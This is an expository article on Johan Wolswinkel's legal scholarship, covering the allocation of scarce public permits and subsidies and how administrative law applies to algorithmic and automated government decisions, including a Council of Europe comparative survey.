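# Johan Wolswinkel's work on scarce public rights and government algorithms

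## Education, academic posts and the doctorate on scarce public rights

Johan Wolswinkel (born 1982) is a Dutch professor of administrative law at Tilburg University who trained in law and mathematics. His early research examined how government distributes permits and subsidies when there are too few for everyone who qualifies. He later also began studying automated decisions by public authorities.

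Wolswinkel studied and took his doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam. Tilburg University lists him as a doctoral researcher at the VU from 2007 to 2011 and as an assistant professor of constitutional and administrative law there from 2011 to 2015. A Toptalent grant from NWO, the Dutch Research Council, funded his doctoral research, and he received the degree cum laude in 2013. According to Tilburg University's *Johan Wolswinkel appointed as Professor of Administrative Law, Market and Data* (2018), he was an associate professor at Tilburg Law School from October 2015 and became full professor on 1 November 2018.

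He has also been a deputy judge at the District Court of Rotterdam since December 2017, and he sits on NWO's internal appeals committee. In 2018 he was a research partner of the Kansspelautoriteit, the Dutch gambling regulator, and his CV from about 2021 (*prof.mr.dr. Johan Wolswinkel*, Tilburg University) still lists that post. He has been a member of Rotterdam's advisory board on algorithms since 2024.

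### When qualifying is not enough

Administrative law governs how public authorities use their powers towards citizens and companies. When a town refuses to let a café open a terrace, administrative law determines what the town may take into account, which steps it has to follow and where the owner can challenge the refusal. Fields such as telecommunications and gambling have their own statutes, but general principles apply in all of them. An authority must treat like cases alike (equality), keep its rules clear and predictable (legal certainty), avoid burdens out of proportion to its aim (proportionality) and give reasons for its decisions. In the Netherlands, the General Administrative Law Act (Awb) sets out some of these principles.

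Much of this law rests on the assumption that whoever meets the conditions for a permit gets one. That works as long as one person's permit takes nothing away from anyone else's, but it stops working once the number of permits is capped. A public right is limited if the number available is fixed in advance. It is scarce if more applicants turn out to meet every condition than there are rights available, so the authority has to refuse someone who qualified.

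To choose which applicants to refuse, an authority needs an allocation procedure. Its criteria are relative, ranking applicants against each other by bid, quality, lot number or time of arrival, whereas an ordinary permit condition, such as a clean record for a gaming-hall licence, is absolute and doesn't depend on the other applicants. Comparing applications also requires a closing date, which an ordinary permit system doesn't need.

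Wolswinkel's thesis, *De verdeling van schaarse publiekrechtelijke rechten* ("The allocation of limited public rights"), subtitled "In search of general rules of allocation law", addressed this problem. In 2017 it won the VAR prize for the best publication on administrative law from 2013 to 2016.

An article he co-wrote as a doctoral researcher had already made the case for looking for *general* rules. In *Schaarse publieke rechten*, van Ommeren, den Ouden and Wolswinkel (2011) started from three disputes then in the Dutch news. The Minister of Economic Affairs had awarded the German company Bard a subsidy worth billions for two wind farms in the North Sea, and its Dutch competitors had to go to court to see the winning application. The authorities had for years renewed certain gambling licences automatically. De Lotto had held the monopoly on sports betting since 1961, and the foreign company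 Betfair never got the chance to compete for it. The minister had also offered the holders of national FM frequencies another six years when their licences ran out in 2011, which dismayed newcomers who had been counting on a new allocation round.

Lawyers in each field treated these as problems of that field. The three authors saw the same questions recurring across fields: how high the ceiling may be, who decides, who may apply, which procedure to use, which principles govern it, and what unsuccessful applicants can do in court. They asked why each field kept working out its own answers, and warned that administrative law would fragment under European pressure unless someone developed a common doctrine. Some common answers were already visible. For example, if only a few parties may do something, their rights should normally expire so that others get a turn.

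### From principles to rules

A common doctrine is difficult because the general principles do not cover ceilings or auctions. Equality requires treating like cases alike, but an official with two licences and five good applications cannot decide what to do on that basis alone. In a 2014 article in English, Wolswinkel set out a way to get from the general principles to such decisions.

Wolswinkel started from the way the Court of Justice of the European Union sometimes presents a concrete allocation rule as a "corollary", or direct consequence, of a general principle. The duty of transparency is the best example. If an authority offers a licence without announcing it, only insiders can apply, so equal treatment of potential applicants implies adequate publicity beforehand. Wolswinkel liked this approach but thought the Court applied it unevenly. In *Costa and Cifone* (2012), the Court based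 the requirement that tender conditions be clear and precise on five overlapping principles and freedoms, so an applicant could hardly predict from the judgment what the next corollary would be.

He filled the gap with economic theory, in particular auction theory and the theory of resource allocation, which studies the general properties of allocation methods. Economics is neutral about ends, so the law has to set the purpose of the allocation. Economics can then show which rules serve that purpose and which other rules follow from those already accepted. For example, it can help determine what an authority must publish. The Court's model applicant, who is reasonably informed and takes ordinary care, resembles the rational bidder of auction theory. How much such a bidder should offer can depend on the ceiling, the procedure and the number of rivals, which is a reason to announce them in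 advance.

The argument relies mainly on two properties from the economic literature. The first is impartiality, which means that if two applicants swap scores, they also swap results, so that only scores count. Impartiality implies equal treatment of equal scores. If two applicants have the same score, swapping their scores changes nothing, so their shares must already be equal. For a right that cannot be split, this means equal chances in a draw. The reverse does not hold, because a town could settle all ties by lot and still let the current licence holder beat better-scoring rivals. Dutch law already obliges authorities to act without prejudice. Wolswinkel argues that a legal system that takes this to require impartial allocation thereby also accepts equal treatment of equal scores.

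Resource monotonicity, the more surprising property, means that raising M, with everything else unchanged, leaves no applicant with less than before. A rule in Dutch subsidy law implicitly depends on it. When an authority announces a lower subsidy ceiling after applications have opened, the cut does not affect applications already submitted. The official justification is legal certainty, but Wolswinkel noticed that the rule also assumes a lower ceiling can never benefit someone who has applied.

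A larger pot of subsidy money is better for applicants, but a larger number of licences to enter a market may not be, because a sole licence brings a monopoly. Suppose five applicants enter a lottery in which a single licence is worth 100 to its holder, while two licences are worth only 30 each because the holders compete. Going from one licence to two doubles each applicant's chance of winning, from 1 in 5 to 2 in 5, but lowers each applicant's expected winnings from 20 to 12. Applying the subsidy rule to such licences would therefore protect applicants against a cut they would welcome, but not against an increase that hurts them.

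The same reasoning explains why subsidy law does not provide for changing the procedure partway through. When the number of rights is fixed, any change that helps one applicant harms another. Judges have been somewhat less strict. In *Prematuur over het primaat*, Hardy and Verboeket (2020) cite a 2018 ruling as showing that an authority may change the method retroactively in a particular case.

These arguments all rest on consistency. They give a court that accepts A a reason to accept B, but they give no such reason to a court that rejects A. Wolswinkel acknowledges that economics cannot settle whether every procedure should be resource monotone. He also acknowledges that it is of little use for the legal test of necessity, which concerns whether a less restrictive procedure would have worked as well.

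### Two licences, five applicants

An invented example shows why the choice of procedure matters. A town has two licences (M = 2) and five qualifying applicants (N = 5), who value a licence at 90, 70, 60, 40 and 20. The town does not know these values.

| Procedure | Winners | Each winner pays | Combined value to the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The two who file first | Nothing | Anything from 60 to 160 |
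| Lottery | Any two; each applicant has a 2 in 5 chance | Nothing | 112 on average |
| Auction at the highest losing bid | The applicants at 90 and 70 | 60 | 160 |

The lottery is equally likely to select any of ten pairs of applicants, and only one pair consists of the two who value the licence most. First come, first served may do better or worse, depending on who hears about the licences early and who applies quickly. Economists sometimes treat it as an auction in which people bid with their waiting time.

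The auction finds the right pair because each applicant does best by bidding his true value. His bid determines whether he wins, but not the price he pays if he does. If the applicant who values a licence at 70 bids only 50, he loses it to the applicant at 60 and forgoes a gain of 10. If the applicant at 60 bids 75, he wins but pays the highest losing bid, which is now 70, or 10 more than the licence is worth to him. This assumes that each applicant knows his own value and wants only one licence.

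"Efficient" here means only that the licences go to the bidders who value them most. Wolswinkel warns against confusing this with what is good for customers afterwards. If the applicant at 90 already runs the only gaming hall in town, part of his 90 may be the value of keeping others out, and the public might be better off if he had lost.

The town can also split a subsidy of €500,000 into five grants of €100,000 (M/N each), so that everyone who qualifies gets something. It can't divide a licence for one gaming hall this way, and dividing a subsidy doesn't help if the shares are too small for any project to start. Where equal shares won't work, equality has to mean something else, most obviously equal chances.

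### The idea in the courts

Dutch judges adopted the principle of equal chances for applicants in 2016, in a case from Vlaardingen, a town near Rotterdam. The town had long refused to allow gaming halls, although one company had been asking to open one since 1987. Around 2004 a developer proposed turning an empty building into a cinema, casino and restaurant, and the town agreed. Drahmann (2017), in *Gelijke kansen bij het verlenen van schaarse vergunningen in het omgevingsrecht*, describes what followed. The council allowed only one licence, within an area so small that only the developer's building was suitable. It adopted the ordinance in 2008 but didn't bring it into force until 2011, by which time the building's new owner had its planning permissions. The licence went to the first applicant, the owner's tenant Hommerson, which had applied fourteen months before the ordinance took effect.

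The company that had been asking since 1987 went to court. The Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for many Dutch administrative disputes, ruled on 2 November 2016 that equality obliges authorities to give potential applicants some real opportunity to compete for a scarce permit. Two further duties follow. Scarce permits cannot as a rule run indefinitely, and the authority must announce in good time that a permit is available, how it will choose, when people can apply and by which criteria it will judge. First come, first served remains possible, but everyone must be able to know when the race starts. (The dispute outlived the ruling. As Raad van State (2021) records, Hommerson and the mayor were before a judge again in August 2021, in a case about the one hall the town allows.)

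The ruling is close to what Wolswinkel had been arguing for, but its documented connection to his thesis is indirect, and the credit belongs to a group of administrative lawyers of which he was one of the younger members. Before ruling, the court asked its advocate-general, Rob Widdershoven, for an opinion, and he worked through the case law and the literature. Jansen, van Ommeren and van Boom (2022), in *De verplichting tot het bieden van mededingingsruimte bij privaatrechtelijk overheidshandelen*, trace the ruling to a debate among administrative lawyers, and cite for it a chapter by van Ommeren in a 2011 volume that Wolswinkel co-edited. Van Ommeren had already made scarce permits the subject of his inaugural lecture at the VU in 2004. Wolswinkel also wrote the commentary on the ruling in one of the Dutch law reports.

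VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, told its members in its *Ledenbrief Schaarse Vergunningen* (2017) that the ruling affected much of their permit-granting. Courts soon applied the norm to school funding and to scarce subsidies. They also recognised unwritten ceilings. In a 2020 case reported by the law firm VBK, 19 applications for 7 berths at a new jetty were enough to establish one. Wolswinkel had already argued in 2014 that a vague condition such as "in the interest of public health" can conceal a maximum, and that an authority that keeps its maximum hidden may in effect be choosing to allocate on a first-come, first-served basis.

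Meanwhile, he and his colleagues extended their search for a general theory to other countries. Adriaanse, van Ommeren and colleagues (2018), including Wolswinkel, opened the book *Scarcity and the State* with the chapter *The Allocation of Limited Rights by the Administration*, first printed in 2016. They complained that lawyers lacked a theory of allocation like those in economics and political theory. A companion volume, introduced by *The allocation of limited rights by the administration* (2016), collected national reports on gambling licences, radio frequencies and CO2 permits.

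Wolswinkel, van Ommeren and den Ouden (2019) then compared Dutch and European law in *Limited Authorisations Between EU and Domestic Law*. They argued that EU law could not support a general doctrine, because its free-movement rules cover only economic activities and sometimes only those of cross-border interest. They endorsed the national principle of equality as the central basis, partly because it can govern general rules as well as individual decisions. This mattered a great deal in Vlaardingen, where the unfairness began with the ordinance and its map.

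Some scholars, including van Ommeren, are not satisfied with equality as a foundation. In November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court extended the Vlaardingen norm to sales of government land in *Didam*, without examining what the norm was based on. Jansen and colleagues accept the extension but find the reasoning thin. They point out that competition in EU law serves the internal market, and argue that domestic law needs a purpose too. They suggest preventing favouritism and getting the most value for society out of the scarce right. They have a point, because choosing between the procedures in the table above requires some aim beyond equal chances, as Wolswinkel's 2014 division of labour already implied. A lottery gives all five applicants the same chance, while the auction gives the applicant at 20 none.

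Wolswinkel has continued to write about scarce public rights. In 2021 he published on scarce subsidies and, with a co-author, on "historical" permits that predate the new norms. A 2025 chapter, "Balancing public interests through limitation, allocation and execution of limited rights", appeared in a Cambridge University Press volume on competitive tendering that he co-edited. Its title refers not only to allocation but also to the decision to set a ceiling and to what happens after the award.

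### Who decides how to share?

Tim Robbe, a lawyer who advises public bodies, took up a more fundamental objection, about who gets to choose, in his VU doctorate, *Verdelingsrecht en democratische rechtsstaat* ("Allocation law and the democratic constitutional state") (Robbe, 2024). He argues that an elected council might have many ideas for using something scarce, and that a duty to organise competition may rule out most of them. He also objects that this duty comes largely from judges, whose main task is to apply law, while making law is primarily the legislature's task.

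Robbe tests the two parts separately. For the first, he uses political philosophy to map the choices a community could make about scarcity, and compares them with the choices the law leaves open. For the second, he asks how firmly the judges' rule connects to an existing norm and whether society broadly agrees with it. Judges overstep their role if the rule is controversial and the connection is weak. He then considers whether the values of the rule of law can justify any loss of democracy.

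Hardy and Verboeket answered an earlier version of this argument, which Robbe had published in 2019 in an article comparing scarce rights to a chocolate cake. Robbe called the norm an unnecessary and unlawful block on politics. Hardy and Verboeket replied that politicians still decide how big the cake is, how many slices it has, who may have one and in what order people queue. The norm requires politicians to be open about these choices and to share out the next cake afresh. Legislation, including a municipal ordinance, may restrict competition if its makers have visibly weighed the interest in competition. With good enough reasons, they may even exclude it, a reading for which Hardy and Verboeket cite Wolswinkel's commentary on Vlaardingen. Judges had little alternative to making law, because the legislature had left a gap and a court must decide the case in front of it.

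The reply is convincing on the freedom to choose a procedure, because a council that wants a lottery can hold one. It is weaker on a council that wants to subsidise a particular local business because it values that business, since the outcome then depends on how demanding judges are about reasons. One of the reassurances also no longer holds. Hardy and Verboeket wrote in 2020 that it was far from certain whether the norm would apply to government contracts under private law, but *Didam* applied it to land sales the following year. Again a court extended the norm without a statute, which is the pattern Robbe objects to.

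## The 2018 chair and the 2020 lecture on arbitrariness and algorithms

In November 2018, Wolswinkel took up the chair in Administrative Law, Market and Data. It combined economic administrative law, which includes the allocation of scarce permits, with administrative information law, which covers what authorities must do with the information they hold. Tilburg University explained the combination with an example from his earlier subject. Competitors' equal chances depend on transparency, but it was still an open question what information or underlying data the authority owes them. According to the announcement, he also wanted to find out whether the new rules emerging for automated decisions, such as those on disclosing the logic behind them, should apply to decisions that officials make without automation.

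He had been working on government data since 2017, when he and the legal scholar Anne Meuwese began leading an NWO project called "Citizen-friendly data communication". It examined how authorities can pass on information and data in a form that citizens can use, and ran until 2022, according to Tilburg University. He spoke about it to the Dutch association for administrative law on 11 October 2018, three weeks before the chair began. Vetzo (2018) reported the talk in *Bestuursrechtelijke uitdagingen in een datagestuurde samenleving*. Wolswinkel observed that lawyers first react to data-driven government with reserve, and thought administrative law could do more to drive good communication. He asked what kind of citizen each set of rules assumes. For instance, the rules on reusing government data suit an honest entrepreneur, but the first case law under them involved someone who abused the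 scheme for his own gain.

He ended the talk with the idea that "analogue" and "digital" administrative law could learn from each other, which became the core of his inaugural lecture. Analogue administrative law is the law developed for human decisions on paper, and digital administrative law consists of the norms emerging for automated ones. Meuwese (2022), in *Artificiële intelligentie en bestuursrecht*, credits him with introducing the pair.

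### AERIUS and SyRI

His two main examples were systems that Dutch authorities already used. One was AERIUS, the computer model that RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, uses to calculate nitrogen deposition, the amount of nitrogen that settles on land and water. An authority deciding whether to permit a larger cattle shed near a nature reserve relies on the result, so its decision depends partly on software that the neighbours can't easily check.

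On 17 May 2017, the Council of State's judges required the authority to publish its choices and the data and assumptions it had used, fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. They did not want the software to become a black box that put objectors at a disadvantage in court. A second AERIUS ruling, of 18 July 2018, required citizens to ask for the calculations and input data early in the procedure and, where possible, to specify which data they mean.

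Wolswinkel thought the two rulings were based on the idea of a litigant who needs some help but must otherwise be alert and self-reliant. He thought judges could also apply the first ruling to decisions made on paper, by expecting the official to set out the data, choices and assumptions behind them. Conversely, the older principle of equality of arms, that both sides in a dispute should have comparable means of making their case, could supply strict conditions for automated decisions.

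SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication") was more controversial. The government used it to link data about people and flag possible fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. On 5 February 2020, less than three weeks after Wolswinkel's lecture, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. According to *Annotatie SyRI* (Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak, 2020), the legislation failed to meet the principles of transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose the authority collected them for) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary).

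The disputes over AERIUS and SyRI reached different courts. Dutch administrative courts review individual decisions, such as a permit that relies on AERIUS, but generally cannot hear a direct challenge to legislation or to the use of a system as such (Verboeket and van den Brink 2026, *Netherlands*). The challenge to SyRI therefore went to a civil court.

Wolswinkel's CV at Tilburg University lists two articles on these subjects from 2020. "AR meets AI" offers an administrative-law perspective on "a new generation of decision-making". Verboeket and van den Brink cite it, among other works, when they explain that Dutch authorities often use algorithms without a specific legal basis because they have discretion to choose the tools that support their tasks, unless a law provides otherwise. The second article, "Autonoom toezicht op autonoom toezicht?" ("Autonomous supervision of autonomous supervision?"),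 appeared in a journal on regulatory supervision and was partly a response to SyRI.

### Algorithms without computers

Wolswinkel gave his inaugural lecture, *Willekeur of algoritme?* ("Arbitrariness or algorithm?"), on 17 January 2020. Tilburg University's *Interaction needed between analog and digital administrative law* (2020) summarises the argument. The Dutch government later repeated several of the definitions in a consultation paper, *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht* (Internetconsultatie.nl).

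Wolswinkel defined an algorithm as a specified and finite series of instructions that turns input into output. Because this definition does not require a computer, he distinguished automated decision-making, which uses a computer system, from algorithmic decision-making, which follows a set of instructions and can be done on paper. A decision is non-algorithmic if the authority had no step-by-step plan in advance for using its power.

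By this definition, much of administrative law was algorithmic long before software. An official who issues a permit after checking that the applicant is an adult, has a clean record and has paid the fee is running an algorithm. A town that auctions two licences at the highest losing bid is also running one. A mayor who decides case by case what public order requires is not running an algorithm, even if she uses a computer to write the decision.

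The definition matters because it gives lawyers a way to apply existing law to software. Wolswinkel wanted them to turn the old principles into concrete requirements for a digital setting, roughly as the AERIUS judges had done when they spelled out what an authority must disclose about a calculation. He also wanted to test new notions, such as "explainability" and "algorithmic accountability", against existing principles. The word "explainability" adds little if it only means giving proper reasons, so lawyers should be able to say what more it demands, if anything. He thought they were too quick to use the supposed black box as an excuse and ought to study how algorithms work, both in legal education and in research.

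This works best for rule-based systems, in which people write the rules. In a case-based system, which uses machine learning, developers supply examples to produce a rule, which the system then applies to new cases. Wolswinkel covered such systems in the lecture, including deep learning, in which hidden layers of calculation sit between input and output. A trained model still meets his definition because it follows a finite series of instructions that existed before the applicant applied. But no legislator or official chose those instructions, and often even the developers can't explain them. "Algorithmic" therefore covers both a checklist that anyone can read and an opaque model, which protects against arbitrariness only in the limited sense that it is consistent.

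### A right instead of a ban

In the lecture, Wolswinkel suggested that citizens might in certain cases have a *right* to an algorithmic decision, to protect them against arbitrary treatment by officials. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a computer if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Wolswinkel and *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018) both treat this as a ban, although national law may make exceptions.

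In a hypothetical town, two officials handle applications for hardship grants. One approves eight out of ten and the other three out of ten, although the files are much alike. An applicant whose file goes to the stricter official has good reason to want a published point score, which would give the same result whichever official handled the file. The equality principle is of limited help to him, because he would have to show that the town treated a similar case differently, and he never sees the other files.

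Wolswinkel's right calls for fixed steps, and the ban in Article 22 applies only when no human is involved, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The town could honour the right by having both officials fill in the same score sheet by hand, and Article 22 would not apply. A conflict arises only if a computer applies the sheet alone, and a statute can authorise that. Article 22 also covers only personal data, so it has little bearing on a nitrogen calculation for a company.

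Much then depends on which cases qualify, and on who writes the score sheet.

### The people who write the steps

Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis addressed the second point in *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat* (2018), which appeared in the month Wolswinkel took up his chair. They followed large agencies that make millions of routine decisions. Officials once met the people whose cases they decided. Later they mostly entered forms into a system, and eventually the system decided most cases itself. In 2014 computers made 77% of child benefit decisions. Computers also handled 90% of about 11 million income tax returns a year.

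Discretion moved to the people who design and program the systems, who never see an individual case. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and devised changes to test on the main operation. The old checks on discretion work poorly for designers and programmers, because managers now monitor the volume of decisions and judges see only the decision in front of them.

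van Eck and colleagues grant half of Wolswinkel's case. Citizens no longer depend on an official's moods and prejudices, and decisions have become more predictable. But suppose that the programmer of the town's point score includes rent, because the town has data on rents, and leaves out medical costs, because it has none. Every applicant with large medical bills now loses, on both desks, every time. Meuwese describes how this happens in practice. Even tightly worded statutes need interpretation before anyone can turn them into code, and decisions gradually come to depend on whatever data the agencies have available.

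The AERIUS duty is a partial answer. It addresses the secrecy, because an authority that has to publish its choices must also publish the choice to ignore medical costs, but it doesn't change the fact that a programmer made a choice that the council should have made.

Mariette Lokin, then a legal adviser at the Dutch tax administration, proposed an earlier remedy at the same 2018 meeting where Wolswinkel spoke. Lawyers would mark up a statute's text with labels such as "condition" or "discretionary power", so that programmers have less to interpret. In her inaugural lecture of 12 June 2026, *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, Lokin (2026) was still asking how the legislature can keep control of digital execution.

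### Cases that do not fit

A point score can also go wrong when its author has the authority to set it. In August 2018 the Raad van State (the Council of State), in its other role as adviser to the government, warned that digital services for large numbers of people force authorities to standardise, at the expense of *maatwerk*, the tailoring of a decision to all the relevant facts. It recommended promoting human reconsideration when a citizen objects to an automated decision. The government summarised the concern in Officiële bekendmakingen, saying that a person's circumstances are left out of the decision unless the algorithm accounts for them.

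In *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration*, Yeung (2023) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities began using a partly self-learning system in 2013 to identify suspected fraudsters. Parents who had made a small administrative error or a late payment were accused of fraud and had to repay all the benefits they had received. Tens of thousands of people, most of them on low incomes, were falsely accused, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

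The selection of suspects was opaque and unequal, and a right to a readable set of steps might have exposed this. The penalty is a harder case for Wolswinkel's argument. A rule that any error means full repayment is almost entirely fixed, and it gives two parents with the same small error the same ruinous demand. The rule isn't arbitrary if the test is whether the authority had a plan in advance, but it is highly disproportionate, and an algorithmic decision offers no protection against that unless someone builds proportionality into the steps. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) examines more broadly how reliance on algorithmic regulation can harm each of six rule-of-law principles.

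The proposed right is therefore more convincing where the relevant facts are few and easy to list than where the law calls for a judgment on someone's whole situation. The town could combine the two approaches by using the score for the first decision and a human for objections. For most applicants, the outcome would then no longer depend on which official handled the file, and the applicant with medical bills could explain his situation. But some of the old discretion would return at the objection stage, where it would help only those who know how to object. Even a successful objection may not be enough. Van Eck and colleagues found that when one agency's automated decision feeds into another's, correcting the first does not always undo the damage in later decisions.

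### How far the old principles stretch

Wolswinkel soon put more weight on legislation. After the European Commission proposed its AI regulation in April 2021, he wrote a position paper for the Dutch Senate, *Algoritmische besluitvorming door de overheid*, in which he called the protection that judges offer through general principles a second-best solution. By then the Supreme Court had adopted the AERIUS approach in tax cases with fully automated decisions. But a court rules after the fact on one application of one system, whereas with a statute authorities and citizens know the rules beforehand.

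He also thought that some of the choices were political. No ban on automated decisions follows from the general principles, for example, so if certain uses ought to be off limits, the legislature has to say so. He did not want to leave the matter to non-binding guidelines, which authorities were struggling to apply, or entirely to the EU. He favoured a regulation in the General Administrative Law Act, and saw two questions for politicians to settle: whether to exclude some uses altogether, and which requirements the remaining ones must meet. SyRI had taught him that a statute is no guarantee either, because the SyRI legislation did contain safeguards and the court found them insufficient. (The paper uses "algorithmic decision-making" for the whole range of automated decisions, so the careful distinction from the lecture is gone.)

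Wolswinkel developed his thinking a little further in an exchange with Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham. In Tilburg's Montesquieu Lecture, Yeung called the spread of automation and data analysis through government since about 2010 "New Public Analytics". She presented it as the successor to New Public Management, the movement from the 1980s that brought markets and business methods into public services. She argued that because New Public Analytics looks purely procedural, governments can use it for almost any end, including anti-democratic ones, while the politics go unnoticed. Her argument is awkward for anyone who relies on fixed procedures for protection, because a government can follow them correctly for a bad purpose.

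In his reply, *New Public Law in Response to New Public Analytics*, Wolswinkel (2023) pointed out that administrative law had already faced some of these challenges under New Public Management. He still held that lawyers can apply its general principles flexibly to automation and data, but added that this flexibility may run into limits, which would increase the need to rethink the field's basic assumptions. His 2020 lecture had presented existing law as building blocks for regulating automated decisions, so his view changed by degree.

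Such a limit might lie at trained models that their own developers cannot explain. The AERIUS duty works for a calculation that an expert can follow once the authority has published its choices, data and assumptions. With such a model, the authority could publish all of these and the applicant might still not learn why she lost.

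## The 2022 Council of Europe survey of automated decisions

Wolswinkel's lecture and his paper for the Dutch Senate covered mainly Dutch and EU law. In late 2021 the Council of Europe hired him to find out how administrative law elsewhere dealt with automated decisions. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had 47 member states at the time. Its European Committee on Legal Co-operation publishes a handbook called *The Administration and You*, which explains 21 principles of administrative law to officials and the public. The 2018 edition mentioned automated decisions under only one principle, privacy and data protection. The committee wanted to revise the handbook and needed a comparative study first.

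According to the Council of Europe's *Administration and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the committee's secretariat originally looked for experts on health care, labour and education as well, but could not find people who knew both the technology and the relevant law. It therefore started with administrative procedure, with Wolswinkel as the expert.

### Sixteen questions to the ministries

Wolswinkel began with the existing literature, arranging it by the handbook's principles. Some of the problems it describes are old ones in a new form. If a statute gives a power to an official but a computer in effect exercises it, the official may have unlawfully delegated it. If the official is supposed to weigh each case separately under the statute, a program that settles all cases in advance may remove discretion the legislature wanted the official to use.

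Wolswinkel drafted a questionnaire based on this review, with sixteen questions on legislation, administrative practice, court rulings and the role of the Council of Europe. It went to the member states on 22 December 2021. The original deadline was 31 January 2022 (Council of Europe, *Abridged Meeting Report*, 2021), but Wolswinkel used every reply that arrived before the end of February. Justice ministries or similar departments in 24 of the 47 states answered, but the Netherlands did not.

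Wolswinkel (2022), in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, defined AI broadly, as computer applications that show abilities people commonly associate with human intelligence. This covers simple decision trees as well as deep learning. Under this definition, decision-making with AI is a part of automated decision-making. The questionnaire was less clear, because it described autonomy as characteristic of AI, and a decision tree has hardly any autonomy, so the ministries may not all have had the same systems in mind.

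He also distinguished systems that support a decision from systems that determine it. A program that flags suspicious benefit claims for an official to examine supports the decision, while one that stops the payment itself determines it. Legislation often draws this line, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, but Wolswinkel called the distinction somewhat artificial. An official with a hundred flagged files and no idea how the program works may accept every flag. This tendency to trust a machine's output is known as automation bias.

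### What the numbers can bear

According to the draft sent to the committee in November 2022, 9 of the 24 states had legislation on automated administrative decisions, and 20 reported no case law on them. Fourteen said the European Convention on Human Rights played a role in regulating such decisions, seven said it did not, and three gave no answer.

The draft's appendix does not quite match these totals. It names only 23 states and has one blank row, and it shows eight states with legislation and thirteen that thought the Convention relevant. The unnamed state would explain both differences. It can't explain the difference on whether other Council of Europe instruments matter, where the text gives eleven states for and eleven against, and the appendix gives nine for and twelve against. The totals are reliable enough to show a general pattern but not to support fine comparisons.

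A bigger difficulty is interpreting the "yes" and "no" answers, because some of the fifteen states counted as having no special legislation still have rules that apply to automated decisions. Sweden counts as a state with legislation because its general statute on administrative procedure allows authorities to make decisions automatically. Denmark counts as a state without it, although its ministry pointed out that the general statutes bind authorities whether or not they use a computer. Every EU member that answered "no" is also directly subject to the GDPR.

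The answers about the Convention have the same problem. The Convention binds all the states that replied, including the seven that said it played no role. Germany, Latvia, Poland and Portugal answered "yes" partly because the Convention applies to anything an authority does, and Sweden or Finland could have given the same reason.

The figure for case law is too low even on the survey's own evidence. Switzerland is counted among the twenty states with no rulings on automated decisions, but under the next question, on AI, it reported a 2019 ruling by its Federal Court. Cantonal police had used a system that recorded passing vehicles and automatically compared the data with other files. The court found that this infringed privacy without a sufficiently precise legal basis.

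Wolswinkel acknowledged that the survey covered only about half of the member states, and that a central ministry may not know about systems that individual agencies introduce on their own. For example, no ministry mentioned the Dutch SyRI judgment, the best-known European judgment on a government algorithm at the time, so he had to add it himself. The United Kingdom was not among the states that replied, although much of the literature behind his questions came from there.

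### Four ways to let a computer decide

The national rules are more informative than the totals. Four of them show how differently legal systems can approach the same question.

Section 28 of the Swedish Administrative Procedure Act allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. The act contains no special safeguards for automated decisions, which must meet the same requirements as decisions made by people.

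Under article 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion. Norway also restricts automation where officials have discretion, unless the law in practice leaves no room for doubt.

French law focuses mainly on what citizens can find out. A 2016 statute requires authorities to tell a person, in the decision itself, that it is based on algorithmic processing. On request, the authority must also explain intelligibly how much and in what way the processing contributed to the decision, which data it used and their sources, which parameters and weights it applied to that person, and which operations it carried out. The authority does not have to disclose secrets protected by law.

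In Poland, the office that handles visas automates only decisions to grant them. A human is involved to some degree in refusals. Poland reported no legislation on automated decisions, so this seems to be the office's own practice rather than a general rule. Latvia's legislation on fines applies a similar idea. If only a technical device has recorded an offence, the authority can impose no more than the minimum fine, because a device can establish little about the circumstances.

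If the town that scores applications for hardship grants let a computer apply the score without an official, Swedish law would allow it, provided that the applicant got proper reasons. German law would allow it only if a provision permitted it and the town had no discretion over who counts as a hardship case. In France, the applicant could ask for the weights and discover that rent counted and medical bills did not. Under the Polish model, the computer could approve her application but not reject it.

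Each approach has a weakness. The Swedish one depends entirely on whether the ordinary safeguards suit decisions made by computer. The German one covers only entirely automatic decisions, so an authority may be able to avoid it by having an official click "approve" on every result. The French right also covers systems that merely support a decision, but the applicant has to ask for the details and make sense of them, and a special statute can narrow the right. In 2019 the French Council of State refused to give a students' union the algorithms used to process applications through Parcoursup, the national platform for university admission, because separate legislation let only the applicants ask for the criteria and the reasons.

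The Polish model protects people against wrongful refusals by a machine. It works well for visas, since giving one traveller a visa normally takes nothing away from another. It would not work for the scarce permits in Wolswinkel's thesis, because if a town has two licences and a computer grants both, it has in effect refused every other applicant.

### General principles, in court and in the conclusions

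Where legislation was missing, courts used the general principles. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court held that a benefits authority had to give adequate reasons for its decision even though the law required it to use a particular computer program. In 2020 Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that automating a decision did not excuse violating the law or the principles of good administration. Portuguese courts mostly dealt with more ordinary failures, such as a tax authority's system that did not apply the legal limits on seizing people's assets.

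These rulings support Wolswinkel's view that the old principles apply to automated decisions, but they also show why he thought applying them wasn't enough. The Czech ruling requires the authority to give reasons, but it gives much less guidance on what counts as a reason when a program has combined forty variables. He concluded that legislatures or courts must always make the principles specific, and that this matters even more for AI because the term covers systems with very different problems.

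His second conclusion was that data protection law dominated the field but left gaps, since it covers only personal data. The Swedish, German and French provisions don't have this limit because they are part of administrative law. But they create a new coordination problem, since an authority may have to satisfy both sets of rules for the same decision.

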